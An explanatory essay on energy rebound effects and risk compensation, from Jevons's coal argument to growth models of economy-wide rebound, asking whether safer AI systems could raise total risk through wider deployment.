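# Energy rebound, risk compensation and whether safer AI could raise total risk

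## How a saving or a safeguard can be offset

Whether safer AI systems reduce total harm depends partly on how people use them. A company that trusts its system more may release it sooner or sell it for riskier work. Two older fields have studied this kind of response. Energy economists call it the rebound effect: a machine that needs less fuel costs less to run, so people run it more, and some of the expected saving disappears. The British economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use. Safety researchers call it risk compensation: people take more risk because a safeguard has lowered the danger, or seems to have lowered it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had offset nearly all the benefit of new car-safety rules by taking more risks.

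The AI version of the argument is more recent. In a 2026 interview with Shapira, the AI safeguards researcher Stephen Casper argued that safety research makes powerful systems less risky to build, so companies will build more of them. How this could happen is clear, but the size of the effect is much harder to estimate.

### Counting total risk

Road-safety researchers split the problem into three factors. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, calculated the expected number of injured people by multiplying the amount of traffic, the number of accidents per unit of traffic and the number of people injured per accident. The same multiplication works for most hazards:

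total risk = risk per use × amount of use × severity

Risk per use is the chance that one unit of the activity, such as a mile driven or a model deployed, causes a given harm. Amount of use is how much of the activity takes place. Severity is how bad the harm is when it happens. Total risk is the expected harm over some period, such as a year.

Common definitions of risk leave out the amount of use. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product-safety standards, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies that definition to AI. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert survey by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, has nearly the same wording. This definition is sensible for judging a single product, but unless the probability covers every use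 in the period, a manufacturer can lower risk in this sense year after year while total harm rises. Nilsson similarly complained that road safety researchers seldom investigate how a safety measure changes the amount of traffic.

A study of pedestrian crossings illustrates the three factors with real data. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, describes Herms's comparison of 400 painted crosswalks with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Cars hit 177 pedestrians at the painted crossings and 31 at the unpainted ones, a ratio of almost six to one. Per person crossing, the painted crossings were about twice as dangerous, which implies that nearly three times as many people used them. Severity was about the same, with roughly one in ten of the people hit dying at either kind of crossing, although the unpainted figure rests on only three deaths. Evans's explanation for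 the doubled risk is that the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behavior did not justify. The extra foot traffic is harder to attribute to the paint, because a city has good reason to paint crossings that are already busy.

### From partial offset to backfire

Suppose people use a machine 1,000 times a year, and each use carries a 1 percent chance of an accident. That gives 10 expected accidents a year. A new safeguard halves the risk per use, so engineers expect 5. But people notice that the machine is safer and use it 40 percent more. With 1,400 uses at 0.5 percent each, there are 7 expected accidents, so the safeguard prevents 3 accidents a year instead of the 5 the engineers predicted.

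The compensation share is the part of the expected fall in risk that people's response takes back:

compensation share = 1 − (actual fall in total risk ÷ expected fall in total risk)

In the example this is 1 − 3/5, or 40 percent. The rebound share for energy is calculated the same way, using savings instead of falls in risk. If a household buys a new boiler that should save 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, then heats an extra room and saves only 700, its rebound share is 30 percent.

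Different amounts of extra use give very different results, even though the safeguard is the same each time:

| Growth in use after risk per use halves | Uses | Expected accidents | Compensation share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5 | 0% | No offset |
| 40% | 1,400 | 7 | 40% | Partial offset |
| 100% | 2,000 | 10 | 100% | Full offset |
| 150% | 2,500 | 12.5 | 150% | Backfire |

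Backfire is a response above 100 percent, which leaves energy use or total risk higher than before the improvement. If risk per use halves, use must more than double for total risk to rise.

The growth in use equals the compensation share in the table only because the safeguard there halves the risk per use. In general, if a safeguard removes a fraction *r* of the risk per use and use grows by a fraction *g*, the compensation share is *g*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and total risk rises once use exceeds 1/(1 − *r*) times its old level. A safeguard that cuts risk per use by 10 percent no longer lowers total risk once use has grown by about 11 percent, while one that cuts it by 90 percent helps until use reaches ten times its old level. Much less growth is needed to cancel a modest safeguard, but a very effective one may also cause more growth.

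Expected accidents are a poor measure of harms that can happen only once. If any single use could cause human extinction, the relevant measure is the chance of surviving all of them. With 1,000 uses at a 1 percent risk each, that chance is about 0.004 percent. Halving the risk per use raises it to about 0.7 percent, and doubling the number of uses then brings it back to about 0.004 percent. Nobody would accept either chance, but the break-even point is almost exactly the same as for expected accidents.

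Evans makes the same comparison with different symbols. The actual improvement in safety is (1 + *f*) times what engineers estimate it would be if everyone behaved as before. The feedback term *f* is the compensation share with a minus sign, so the machine above has *f* = −0.4. In one experiment Evans describes, drivers had to decide when to cross in front of an oncoming car. A car with stronger acceleration should have given them an extra 0.50 seconds of margin, but they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, giving back about 74 percent of the improvement. That is a share of the safety margin in seconds, and the share for accidents could be different. If a safety measure makes people more careful, *f* is positive and the improvement is larger than the engineers estimated.

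Evans disliked the phrase "risk compensation" because it names a cause, when researchers usually observe only a gap between the expected and actual results. The engineers may have been too optimistic, or use may have been growing anyway. The second possibility is a serious problem for measuring compensation in AI. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and by September OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Safeguards and products both improved over the same years. Only the growth that would not have happened without the safeguards counts towards the compensation share, and nobody can work that out from user numbers alone.

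### Cheaper use and less dangerous use

An efficient car makes each mile cheaper, so people drive more, which can offset the energy saving. Risk compensation doesn't require a change in price. A driver with better brakes pays the same per mile but can go faster without feeling in more danger.

That driver may travel no further but drive more dangerously, which pushes risk per use back up without changing the amount of use. The response can also affect severity, since speed influences both how often accidents happen and how badly they hurt people, as Nilsson points out. An estimate based only on the amount of use will miss these responses.

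People also have to notice protection before they can respond to it. A more efficient engine lowers the fuel bill whether or not the driver understands it, but most drivers have never heard of the protective beams inside their car doors. Evans expected *f* to be very close to zero for a measure like that. People also respond mainly to danger to themselves, while total risk includes danger to others.

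A more reliable AI system can be both cheaper to use and less risky for its developer to release widely. Customers can spend less time checking the output, and the developer faces a smaller chance of a lawsuit or a disaster. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on Risk Compensation*, describes the developer's response in terms of prices too, because a safety gain can act like a price cut on more capable or more widely deployed AI, and the developer then "buys" more of it.

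The extra use has value for the people who choose it. A family that heats another room is warmer, and a hospital that trusts a diagnostic system enough to use it on more patients may save some of them. Whether a rise in total risk leaves the world worse off therefore depends on these benefits as well as the added harm.

### What counts as more AI

Applying the accounting to AI requires a few terms. An AI developer is any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI systems. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A system's capabilities are the tasks it can perform and how well it performs them. Deployment means putting a system into real use.

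Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developer intends. Bengio and colleagues define it more broadly, to include the intentions and values of users or of society. A safeguard is a measure that protects against harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon. Alignment alone would not always prevent that kind of harm, because a system that follows its users' instructions, as its developer intended, can still help a user who wants to hurt people. Safety work includes both alignment and safeguards, and means research or engineering that lowers the risk of an AI system at a given capability and amount of use. It does not include what developers and users then do with the safer system.

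*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes a formula for AI much like the one for roads. It multiplies a system's failure rate on a benchmark (a standard test) by how common the tested situation is in real use and by how severe the harm is. A developer that halves the failure rate on the test improves the first number, but the test doesn't show what will happen to the other two.

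More AI use can mean more users, which is like having more cars on the road. It can also mean more autonomy for AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools and acting with little human oversight. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives each step a small chance of a harmful action. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 and a person reviews the work every 100 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action before the review is about 1 percent. If the person comes to trust the agent and reviews its work only every 1,000 steps, the chance rises to about 9.5 percent. The paper describes this growth as faster than proportional. That seems to be a mistake if the chance per step is constant, because the growth is then slightly slower than proportional. Estimating the chance per step is harder than this calculation,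 and the paper warns that harmful actions are rare and that attackers keep changing the odds.

Whether the longer run counts as more use or riskier use depends on the unit. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lets the analyst count requests, sessions, transactions or decisions. The longer run appears as more use if the analyst counts steps, and as a higher risk per session if the analyst counts sessions. Either choice is fine, but switching partway through would make the comparison meaningless. The framework also separates a failure from the harm that may follow. It credits Srivastava and Sah with a formula in which automation leaves the chance of failure unchanged but affects the chance that a failure turns into harm. This fits the trusting reviewer, who doesn't make the agent err more often but catches fewer of its errors in time. *R-BED* does not present its formulas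 as validated forecasts, and they are more useful for keeping the factors separate than for predicting a number.

Finally, developers may respond to better safety by deploying a more capable model. For simplicity, Trammell uses a single variable for how capable an AI is and how widely it is deployed. An estimate of total risk has to separate the two, because a more capable model can also do more damage when it fails. A model with more access can do more damage too. For example, an agent that can send payments for a whole bank can cause larger losses than one that can only draft emails.

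*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, uses the example of a rock climber to show how a safeguard can make an accident more severe. Chalk improves the climber's grip and makes each move safer, so she gets higher before she falls, and the fall is worse. The paper argues that under these conditions it would be better not to give her the chalk, and that some AI safety measures could work the same way. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that she will certainly fall at some point, and from higher up than she would without chalk. If the chalk might get her safely to the top, the lower chance of a fall has to be weighed against the greater height of any fall.

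In the earlier example, the risk per use halved and people used the machine 40 percent more, so expected accidents fell from 10 to 7. If people have also moved to a more powerful version, and each accident does 50 percent more damage, those 7 accidents do as much harm as 10.5 of the old ones. The compensation share is then 110 percent, although use is still far from doubling.

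## Fuel efficiency and the direct rebound

Energy is a good field for measuring how people respond to an improvement, because fuel has a price and meters record how much people burn. The direct rebound is the extra use of a service that has become cheaper to run. What people do with the money they save counts towards the economy-wide rebound instead.

### Jevons and British coal

In the 1860s, people who feared that Britain's coal would run out often took comfort in better engines and furnaces, which got more work out of each ton. Jevons (1865), in *The Coal Question*, called this reasoning "wholly a confusion of ideas". He thought efficient use was the main reason the country burned so much coal, and that further gains in efficiency would make it burn more.

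Jevons's chief example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine had no piston. It pressed steam directly onto the water it was lifting, and wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run. Jevons remarked that it "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Thomas Newcomen added a piston, John Smeaton nearly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design, and James Watt improved it much further with a separate condenser. Engineers compared these machines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. In Jevons's table, the old engines averaged about 5.6 million in 1769, Watt's improved engine reached 21.6 million in the 1770s, and the best engines reached 80 million in 1850. That is a fourteenfold gain, though it compares the average engine of 1769 with the best ones of 1850.

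Each improvement made new jobs worth doing. Mine owners could pump out flooded pits, and towns could drain low ground. Jevons expected the same of the steam plough. In his day it cost about as much to run as a team of horses, so he thought a modest saving in fuel would bring it into common use.

Jevons used blast furnaces as an example. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, the ironmaster's profits rise and attract new investors. They build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and customers buy more of it. Jevons argued that the additional furnaces eventually burn more coal than the efficiency gain saves. Where coal use did not rise within the iron industry, he expected cheap iron to increase it in others.

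Jevons took his best figures from the Scottish iron industry. Ironmasters there began to heat the air they blew into their furnaces (the "hot blast"), and the coal needed to make a ton of pig iron fell from 7 tons to between 2 and 2.5. Between 1830 and 1863, Scotland's output of pig iron rose from 37,500 tons to 1,160,000. Using the lower figure for 1863, Jevons calculated that the furnaces' coal use rose from 262,500 tons to 2,320,000. He called this a tenfold increase, though his own numbers give a little under nine.

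With the old furnaces, 2,320,000 tons of coal would have made about 331,000 tons of iron, so the hot blast raised coal use only if Scotland would have made less than that in 1863 without it. National output in Jevons's table grew by about 5.5 percent a year between 1825 and 1863, and at that pace Scotland would have reached only about 220,000 tons. Backfire is therefore plausible but not certain, because a small, young industry might have grown faster than the national average even without the hot blast.

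The case for the country as a whole is weaker. Jevons's engine figures end in 1850, and official figures for coal output began only in 1854. Other writers' estimates from around 1850 ranged from under 32 million tons a year to over 56 million. Jevons rejected them and worked backwards from recent growth, so he had no measured series of coal use for the decades in which the engines improved most. From 1854 to 1863 output rose from 64.7 million tons to 86.3 million, or about 3.3 percent a year. Britain's population was also growing in those years, its cotton imports had nearly doubled within a decade, and Jevons noted that trade had sped up after the move to free trade.

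He would not have accepted these as separate causes, because he thought efficient engines had made most of that industry possible. That is a claim about the whole economy, and coal statistics alone can't settle it.

Jevons also left household fires out of the argument, although they burned about a third of the coal. He wrote that if people gave up the comfort of a good fire, most of the coal they saved would remain for later generations. He was describing people going without heat, not how they would use a more efficient fireplace.

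### When a saving backfires

Jevons's account of the furnaces depends on how strongly customers respond to cheaper iron. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price changes by 1 percent. It is normally negative, since people buy less when the price rises. Only its size matters here, so the minus sign can be left out.

Two relationships give the condition for backfire:

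energy use = amount of service ÷ efficiency

fuel cost per unit of service = fuel price ÷ efficiency

For a car, the service is miles driven and the efficiency is miles per gallon. Suppose that efficiency is multiplied by *m* and the price of fuel stays the same. The fuel cost of each mile is then divided by *m*. If demand has a constant elasticity of size *e*, the number of miles is multiplied by *m*ᵉ. Dividing by the gain in efficiency gives the effect on fuel:

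new fuel use ÷ old fuel use = *m*ᵉ ÷ *m* = *m*ᵉ⁻¹

Because *m* is greater than 1, fuel use rises only if *e* is greater than 1, which means that driving has to grow by a larger proportion than efficiency did.

A household that drives 10,000 miles a year at 25 miles per gallon burns 400 gallons. A car that is 25 percent more efficient would cover the same distance on 320 gallons, a saving of 20 percent. If the elasticity of distance driven with respect to fuel efficiency is 0.2, the household drives 4.6 percent further and burns about 335 gallons. Its fuel use falls by 16.3 percent instead of 20, so the rebound share, the part of the expected saving lost to extra driving, is 18 percent. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the household drives 25 percent further and burns 400 gallons, the same as with the old car. If it is 1.3, the household drives 34 percent further and burns about 428 gallons,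 6.9 percent more than with the old car.

For small improvements the rebound share almost equals the elasticity, and researchers often treat them as the same number. Even for this fairly large improvement the two are close, with a rebound share of 18 percent and an elasticity of 20 percent.

The formula assumes that people respond in the same proportion at every price. Steam engines show why that can be wrong. While an engine costs more to run than horses, nobody uses it, and a small gain in efficiency doesn't change that. A further gain can make it cheaper than horses, and its use then grows from almost nothing. Once engines do most of the work that suits them, another gain of the same size has much less effect.

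### Saturation, income and the share of fuel in the cost

The same thing happens in homes. People who keep the heating low to save money will turn it up when it gets cheaper, but few people want their living room at 27°C, however cheap the heating is. This is called saturation, which means that the more of a service people already have, the less they want extra. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), a large review for the UK Energy Research Centre, found that the temperature rise after an efficiency improvement shrinks as the starting temperature approaches 21°C.

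Poorer households are usually further from that point. Sorrell describes a study of 440 Canadian households in which the average rebound share was 38 percent, with 29 percent for high-income groups and 47 percent for low-income ones. An evaluation of a British programme for low-income homes found that more efficient heating systems had not reduced fuel use. Faulty installation can also prevent savings, so this result doesn't show a behavioral rebound of 100 percent.

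Sorrell also describes a village in India where the government gave out solar-charged lamps. Families went from two hours of kerosene light a day to four hours from a mix of old and new lamps. The direct rebound was about 50 percent, and up to 80 percent for some households. Families also cooked with the kerosene they saved, or sold it, so the programme saved no energy overall. The free lamps and subsidised kerosene make this case unusual, but the rebound was large mainly because people had far less light than they wanted. In such places, efficiency can also bring in people who could not afford the service before, so all of their consumption is new.

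Fuel is often only a small part of what a service costs. In an example from Sorrell, doubling a service's energy efficiency cuts its total cost by 25 percent if energy is half of that cost, but by only 5 percent if energy is a tenth. Suppose demand is very sensitive to total cost, with an elasticity of 2. Use then grows by about 78 percent in the first case and 11 percent in the second. Energy use would rise only if use of the service more than doubled, so neither case backfires. If energy were the only cost, an elasticity of 2 would be far above the threshold for backfire.

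If an efficient air conditioner costs more to buy than an ordinary one, fewer people will buy a first or second unit. Those who do will still run it for longer, because each hour of use costs less.

### Time as part of the price

For many services, the most valuable input is the user's own time. Sorrell describes an American field trial, reported by Davis in 2007, in which 98 households received washing machines that used 48 percent less energy and 41 percent less water per wash. The researchers had recorded how each household used its old machine for two months beforehand, so they could compare its use before and after the switch. The weight of clothes washed rose by 5.6 percent, mostly because people put more into each load.

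If energy use had risen in proportion to the weight of clothes washed, the rebound share would have been about 6 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because fuller loads need less extra energy than additional loads, and savings on water and detergent explain part of the increase. Davis estimated that time makes up 80 to 90 percent of the cost of washing clothes, so even a large cut in the energy bill hardly changes the cost of another load. The trial covered only volunteers who already owned a machine, so it could not detect first-time purchases.

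Driving also takes time, and an automated car could make that time less of a burden by letting the driver work or rest. Taiebat, Stolper and Xu (2019), in *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use*, estimated how much more Americans might travel as a result. In their model, the price of a mile is its fuel cost plus the monetary value of the time it takes. They compared households that faced different costs, using the 2017 National Household Travel Survey, with 114,923 households in the main sample. The survey doesn't record how much people value their time, so the researchers estimated this from income, valuing time on work-related trips at the full hourly wage and time on other trips at half.

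When both responses were estimated together, the elasticity of travel was 0.10 for fuel cost and 0.40 for time cost. Estimating the fuel response alone gave 0.14. The two costs tend to rise together, so a study that leaves out time cost counts some of the response to it as a response to fuel cost. Low-income households responded more to fuel costs than the richest did (0.15 against 0.11), while the richest responded more to time costs (0.47 against 0.29).

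Taiebat and colleagues suggest that households may react differently to a dollar of fuel and a dollar's worth of time. Their elasticities do not show this, because they measure responses to percentage changes in cost, and in the survey a mile cost an average of about 10 cents in fuel and nearly 60 cents in time. A 1 percent cut in the time cost is therefore worth almost six times as much as a 1 percent cut in the fuel cost, but the response was only four times as large.

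They forecast that an average household with automated cars would travel between 2 and 47 percent more, depending on how far fuel and time costs fell. They also calculated that a 38 percent fall in time cost would cancel the energy saving from a 20 percent gain in fuel efficiency. The formula for the car gives nearly the same answer. With these elasticities, the efficiency gain alone would increase travel by only about 2 percent. Adding the fall in time cost brings the increase to about 23 percent, slightly more than the 20 percent at which fuel use returns to its old level.

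The researchers had no automated cars to observe and do not claim much precision. They left out the car's purchase price, and also congestion, which would discourage some of the extra trips. On the other hand, an automated car can drive around empty without taking up anyone's time.

Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, cites the same range of 2 to 47 percent in an argument about the side effects of AI. Pérez-Ortiz also cites Onat and colleagues (2023), who found that automation lowers a vehicle's operating emissions by 21 percent on average through better fuel economy. Over the full life cycle, though, automated electric cars may emit about 8 percent more than electric cars without automation. The 8 percent figure includes manufacturing and infrastructure as well as extra travel, so it isn't a rebound estimate, but it points in the same direction as the upper part of the forecast.

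Faster travel can have a similar effect. Sorrell notes that the total distance people travelled in the United Kingdom rose by 52 percent between 1975 and 2005, while the time they spent travelling rose by only 17 percent. People used much of the extra speed to go further. Rising incomes, however, tend to reduce the fuel rebound. As people's time becomes more valuable, fuel makes up a smaller share of the full cost of a trip, which includes the value of that time, so a more efficient engine has less effect on the total.

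### Estimates for homes and cars

Sorrell's review is old but unusually thorough, and it separates the quality of the evidence from the size of the effect. For the wealthy countries of the OECD, it gives these estimates of the long-run direct rebound:

| Service | Range of estimates | Best guess | Studies | Confidence in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private cars | 5–87% | 10–30% | 17 | High |
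| Home heating | 1.4–60% | 10–30% | 9 | Medium |
| Home cooling | 1–26% | 1–26% | 2 | Low |
| Other household services | 0–49% | Under 20% | 3 | Low |

None of the ranges reaches 100 percent, so for cars, most of the fuel savings that engineers expected do occur. Sorrell thinks the 87 percent estimate is probably too high because it comes from a study that measured how driving responds to all running costs, including tyres and maintenance. Two other studies used the same American household survey but got very different estimates, one of them close to zero. Studies of whole states or countries agree more closely.

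One of the most careful of these is by Small and Van Dender. The 2005 version, which Sorrell describes, used data for all 50 American states and the District of Columbia over more than three decades up to 2001. People who expect to drive a lot have a good reason to buy an efficient car, so a simple comparison of efficient and inefficient cars would mislead. Small and Van Dender therefore estimated the number of cars, their fuel efficiency and the miles driven together, so that each could affect the others. They found that ignoring the influence of expected driving on car choice could make the rebound look much larger than it was.

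Their estimate for the whole period was 4.5 percent in the short run and 22 percent in the long run, when people have had time to change their cars and habits. At 1997 to 2001 levels of income, fuel prices and urbanisation, the figures fell to 2.2 and 10.7 percent. If that is right, the rebound from efficient cars had roughly halved as Americans grew richer. Sorrell is more cautious, because two-fifths of the decline depends on an effect of fuel costs that was not statistically significant, and because the model implies a negative rebound in some states, which is unlikely. Using the model to project further declines as incomes rise would make that second problem worse.

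Across 15 studies that compared home heating before and after an efficiency improvement, energy savings usually fell short of engineers' predictions by 10 to 50 percent. Much of this gap was not a rebound, because it had nothing to do with people's choices. In one British study, thermal images of insulated homes showed that a fifth of the cavity-wall area had no insulation. Evans similarly objected to blaming the whole shortfall in road safety gains on people's behavior.

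Indoor temperatures typically rose by 0.4 to 0.8°C after the improvement, and residents' behavior explained only about half of the rise. The other half was mostly physical, since an insulated house stays warmer overnight even if nobody touches the thermostat. Heating a home by one extra degree can raise energy use by 10 percent or more, so these rises matter. Sorrell concluded that the direct rebound for heating should usually be under 30 percent. However, most of the 15 studies had no control group, and some lasted only a month, which is too short to capture a change of habits.

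### Why fuel prices are an imperfect guide

Few of the driving studies measure the response to efficiency itself. Fuel efficiency changes slowly and varies little between states, while fuel prices move much more. Researchers therefore usually measure how driving responds to the price of fuel, or to the fuel cost per mile, and assume that people would respond to greater efficiency in the same way. Small and Van Dender also tried to estimate the response to efficiency directly, but their estimate was small and they could not distinguish it from zero. They relied on the cost per mile because that model fitted the data better.

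Drivers' response to fuel prices can overstate their response to efficiency, because a better engine often makes the car more expensive to buy and cheaper fuel does not. The two differ in other ways too, although in theory a driver who saves a tenth of the fuel cost of a mile shouldn't care which one the saving comes from.

People also respond more to rising prices than to falling ones. According to a study that Sorrell cites, energy demand in the United Kingdom fell five times as much after the price rises of the late 1970s as it rose after prices collapsed in the mid-1980s. A household that insulates its loft when fuel is expensive doesn't remove the insulation when fuel gets cheap. An efficiency gain is like a fall in price, so estimates of the rebound based on years of rising prices will probably be too high.

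Rebound estimates also depend heavily on what is measured. When fuel prices rise, people drive less, but over time they also buy more efficient cars. A study of fuel sales counts both responses, but only the change in driving is part of the rebound. An average of 51 estimates based on fuel sales implies a long-run rebound of up to 64 percent for cars. Three estimates based on distance driven put it at about 30 percent. The economist Daniel Khazzoom relied on the first kind of evidence in 1980, when he argued that more efficient heating and cooking appliances could backfire. Later estimates of household demand for fuel and electricity were mostly below 1, the threshold for backfire.

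These problems mostly make the rebound look too large, but others make it look too small. A study of miles driven doesn't count the extra fuel a family burns if it spends the saving on a heavier car and drives no further. A study that covers only a few years will miss people who move further from work because commuting has become cheaper.

Nearly all of these studies cover households in rich countries, where people already drive a good deal and keep their homes fairly warm. Sorrell found almost no statistical estimates of the direct rebound for factories and other producers, the case that interested Jevons most.

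## Economy-wide rebound and the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate

The economy-wide rebound includes the direct rebound, the effects of people spending the money they save, and the effects of more efficient factories on the rest of the economy. Studies of driving and heating don't track that spending and can't detect the factories' effects. The economy-wide rebound is much harder to measure than the direct rebound, and probably larger.

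### What direct estimates miss

A family that saves $300 a year on petrol by driving a more efficient car will probably spend it on something else. A flight would cancel much of the fuel saving, while books or cinema tickets would cancel very little. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, report that most recent estimates put the rebound from this respending at about 5 to 15 percent. This rebound is fairly small because most other purchases take less energy per dollar than petrol. If the efficient car cost more to buy, the family also has less left to spend.

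Efficiency can lower the price of energy too. If American drivers need less oil, the world price falls and people elsewhere burn more. For a small change, the share of the saving lost in this way is

price rebound = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

The supply elasticity is the percentage by which producers raise their output when the price rises by 1 percent. With a demand elasticity of 0.4 (again leaving out the minus sign) and a supply elasticity of 1, the loss is 29 percent. With a demand elasticity of 0.6 and a supply elasticity of 0.2, it is 75 percent. Gillingham and colleagues think oil producers respond strongly to prices in the long run, so they expect a loss of 20 to 30 percent. Cheaper energy cannot cause backfire on its own, because the price stays down only as long as people buy less energy in total.

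Low prices can also discourage energy companies from investing. Supply then shrinks and prices recover, which can make the rebound smaller in the long run than in the short run (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021, *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*).

In industry, efficiency makes energy-intensive products cheaper compared with other goods, so customers buy more of them. Exports can make this effect very large. Brockway and colleagues describe two models of a 5 percent efficiency gain across all production. The rebound was about 30 percent for the United Kingdom as a whole but over 130 percent for Scotland, mainly because Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales and could sell more at a lower price. But some of a region's extra output replaces production elsewhere, so in a model of German industry, the rebound was smaller worldwide than within Germany.

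Efficiency also makes the economy more productive. People earn more and companies invest more, and the extra spending and investment use energy. Some of the growth comes from new uses, such as draining flooded mines that were unworkable before the steam engines Jevons described. New techniques can spread to other industries, but this doesn't always raise energy use. Gillingham and colleagues give the example of lighter materials developed for aircraft, which could also make cars lighter.

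### Khazzoom, Brookes and the postulate

In the 1980s, the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Len Brookes revived Jevons's argument. Khazzoom started with household appliances and how people respond when a service becomes cheaper, while Brookes started with the growth of whole economies. In *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, Saunders (1992) named their combined claim after them. It states that if the real price of energy stays fixed, efficiency gains raise energy use above what it would have been without those gains.

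A continued rise in a country's energy use does not confirm the postulate. The postulate assumes a fixed energy price, which rules out the rebound from cheaper oil. If it is true, the extra energy use must come from substitution and growth.

Sorrell and Dimitropoulos (2007), in *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect*, examined Brookes's three main arguments in detail. One, which relied on historical work by Sam Schurr, was that better forms of energy, especially electricity, had made labour and machinery so much more productive that output grew faster than energy efficiency. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos object that Schurr's evidence is mainly about switching to better fuels rather than getting more work out of the same fuel.

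Brookes also criticised the usual way of calculating energy savings. Analysts often estimate how much energy today's economy would use at the efficiency of some earlier year, and count the difference as a saving. But if the economy could not have grown this large without the efficiency gains, they are comparing it with one that could not have existed. The same problem arose with the Scottish ironworks, and it is a good reason to distrust large claimed savings. However, it doesn't show how much of the growth depended on efficiency, which we would need to know to support the postulate.

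Brookes's remaining argument was that when an oil shock makes energy expensive, efficiency helps the economy cope, so energy use settles at a higher level than it would have without the efficiency gains. His model assumes that demand for useful energy always grows faster than income, and by 2007 nobody had updated the study behind that assumption.

Sorrell and Dimitropoulos found no strong evidence that every cost-effective efficiency gain backfires. They still thought energy analysts had dismissed Brookes too quickly, because much of the same evidence pointed to a large rebound.

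### Saunders's growth model

Saunders tested the postulate in neoclassical growth theory, which treats the economy roughly as one large firm that turns capital, labour and energy into output. The production function gives the output for any combination of these inputs. Whether the postulate holds depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1 percent fall in the price of energy relative to other inputs leads firms to use 0.5 percent more energy relative to those inputs.

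A simplified version of the model shows why this number matters so much. Suppose that efficiency is multiplied by *m*, the price of energy is fixed, and the elasticity of substitution is a constant *s*. Firms buy energy until one more unit adds only as much to output as it costs. Useful energy, such as heat or motion, has become cheaper, so they use more of it for each unit of output. The effect on the fuel or electricity they buy is

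new energy per unit of output ÷ old energy per unit of output = *m*ˢ⁻¹

This condition has the same form as the one for driving, with the elasticity of substitution in place of the elasticity of demand. If *s* is below 1, each unit of output takes less energy than before.

Output grows as well. Let *c* be energy's share of total costs, and keep the amounts of capital and labour fixed. After a 1 percent gain in efficiency, energy per unit of output changes by (*s* − 1) percent and output rises by about *cs*/(1 − *c*) percent. Together these change energy use by *s*/(1 − *c*) − 1 percent. Engineers would expect a fall of 1 percent, so the rebound share is

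rebound share = *s* ÷ (1 − *c*)

If energy makes up 5 percent of costs, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Rebound share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Full saving |
| 0.25 | 26% | Partial rebound |
| 0.5 | 53% | Partial rebound |
| 0.95 | 100% | No saving |
| 1 | 105% | Backfire |
| 1.5 | 158% | Backfire |

The choice of production function can determine how much rebound a model predicts, whatever the data show. A Leontief function combines inputs in fixed proportions, so its elasticity of substitution is 0 and the model has no rebound. The Cobb–Douglas function, which economists often use because the mathematics is easy, has an elasticity of 1 and always gives backfire. Other functions let the researcher choose the elasticity. According to *The Energy Rebound Battle* in Issues in Science and Technology, Saunders tried several functions and got different results, but they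 always depended on how easily one input could replace another.

Economists disagree about how easy substitution is, and Sorrell and Dimitropoulos describe the measurements as confusing and contradictory. According to Brockway and colleagues, two of the large models behind the climate scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assume values between 0.2 and 0.5. In the simplified model, that range would give a rebound of 21 to 53 percent.

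The table also shows that growth adds little to rebound when energy is a small part of costs. With an elasticity of 0.5, substitution alone gives a rebound of 50 percent, and the extra output raises it to only 53 percent. Letting firms invest some of that output in new capital adds about one more percentage point.

Growth matters much more if the same technology makes labour and capital more productive. Saunders found that such gains also increase energy use. In the simplified model, at a fixed energy price, a 1 percent rise in the productivity of all other inputs raises energy use by 1 percent. Suppose a new machine is 10 percent more energy-efficient and makes the other inputs 5 percent more productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, the efficiency gain cuts energy use by a little over 4 percent, but the productivity gain raises it back to about its original level. The rebound is therefore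 about 100 percent if the whole machine is counted as an efficiency improvement, but 53 percent if only its lower energy needs are counted.

Saunders thought the postulate had become much harder to dismiss, though he did not think he had proved it. Growth models of this kind assume that new technology is free, markets are fully competitive and everyone who wants a job has one. One critique was that the model should distinguish energy from the services it provides. Saunders (2000) replied in *Does Predicted Rebound Depend on Distinguishing Between Energy and Energy Services?* that adding a separate energy-services sector left the results unchanged.

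### Estimates for whole economies

Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of the economy-wide rebound. Twenty-one used computable general equilibrium models, which are large sets of equations describing how producers, consumers and markets affect one another. A researcher runs the model with and without an efficiency gain and compares the energy use. The average rebound was 58 percent and the median 55 percent.

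These results depend heavily on the assumptions. One study of Italy had a main estimate of 21 percent, but its other runs ranged from 5 to 210 percent. In a British model, the rebound for electricity was 21 percent if the supply of labour was fixed, and 47 percent if people worked more when wages rose. Nearly all the models also treat the efficiency gain as free, but a factory that pays for better equipment has less money for other things, so these models may overstate the rebound from expensive improvements.

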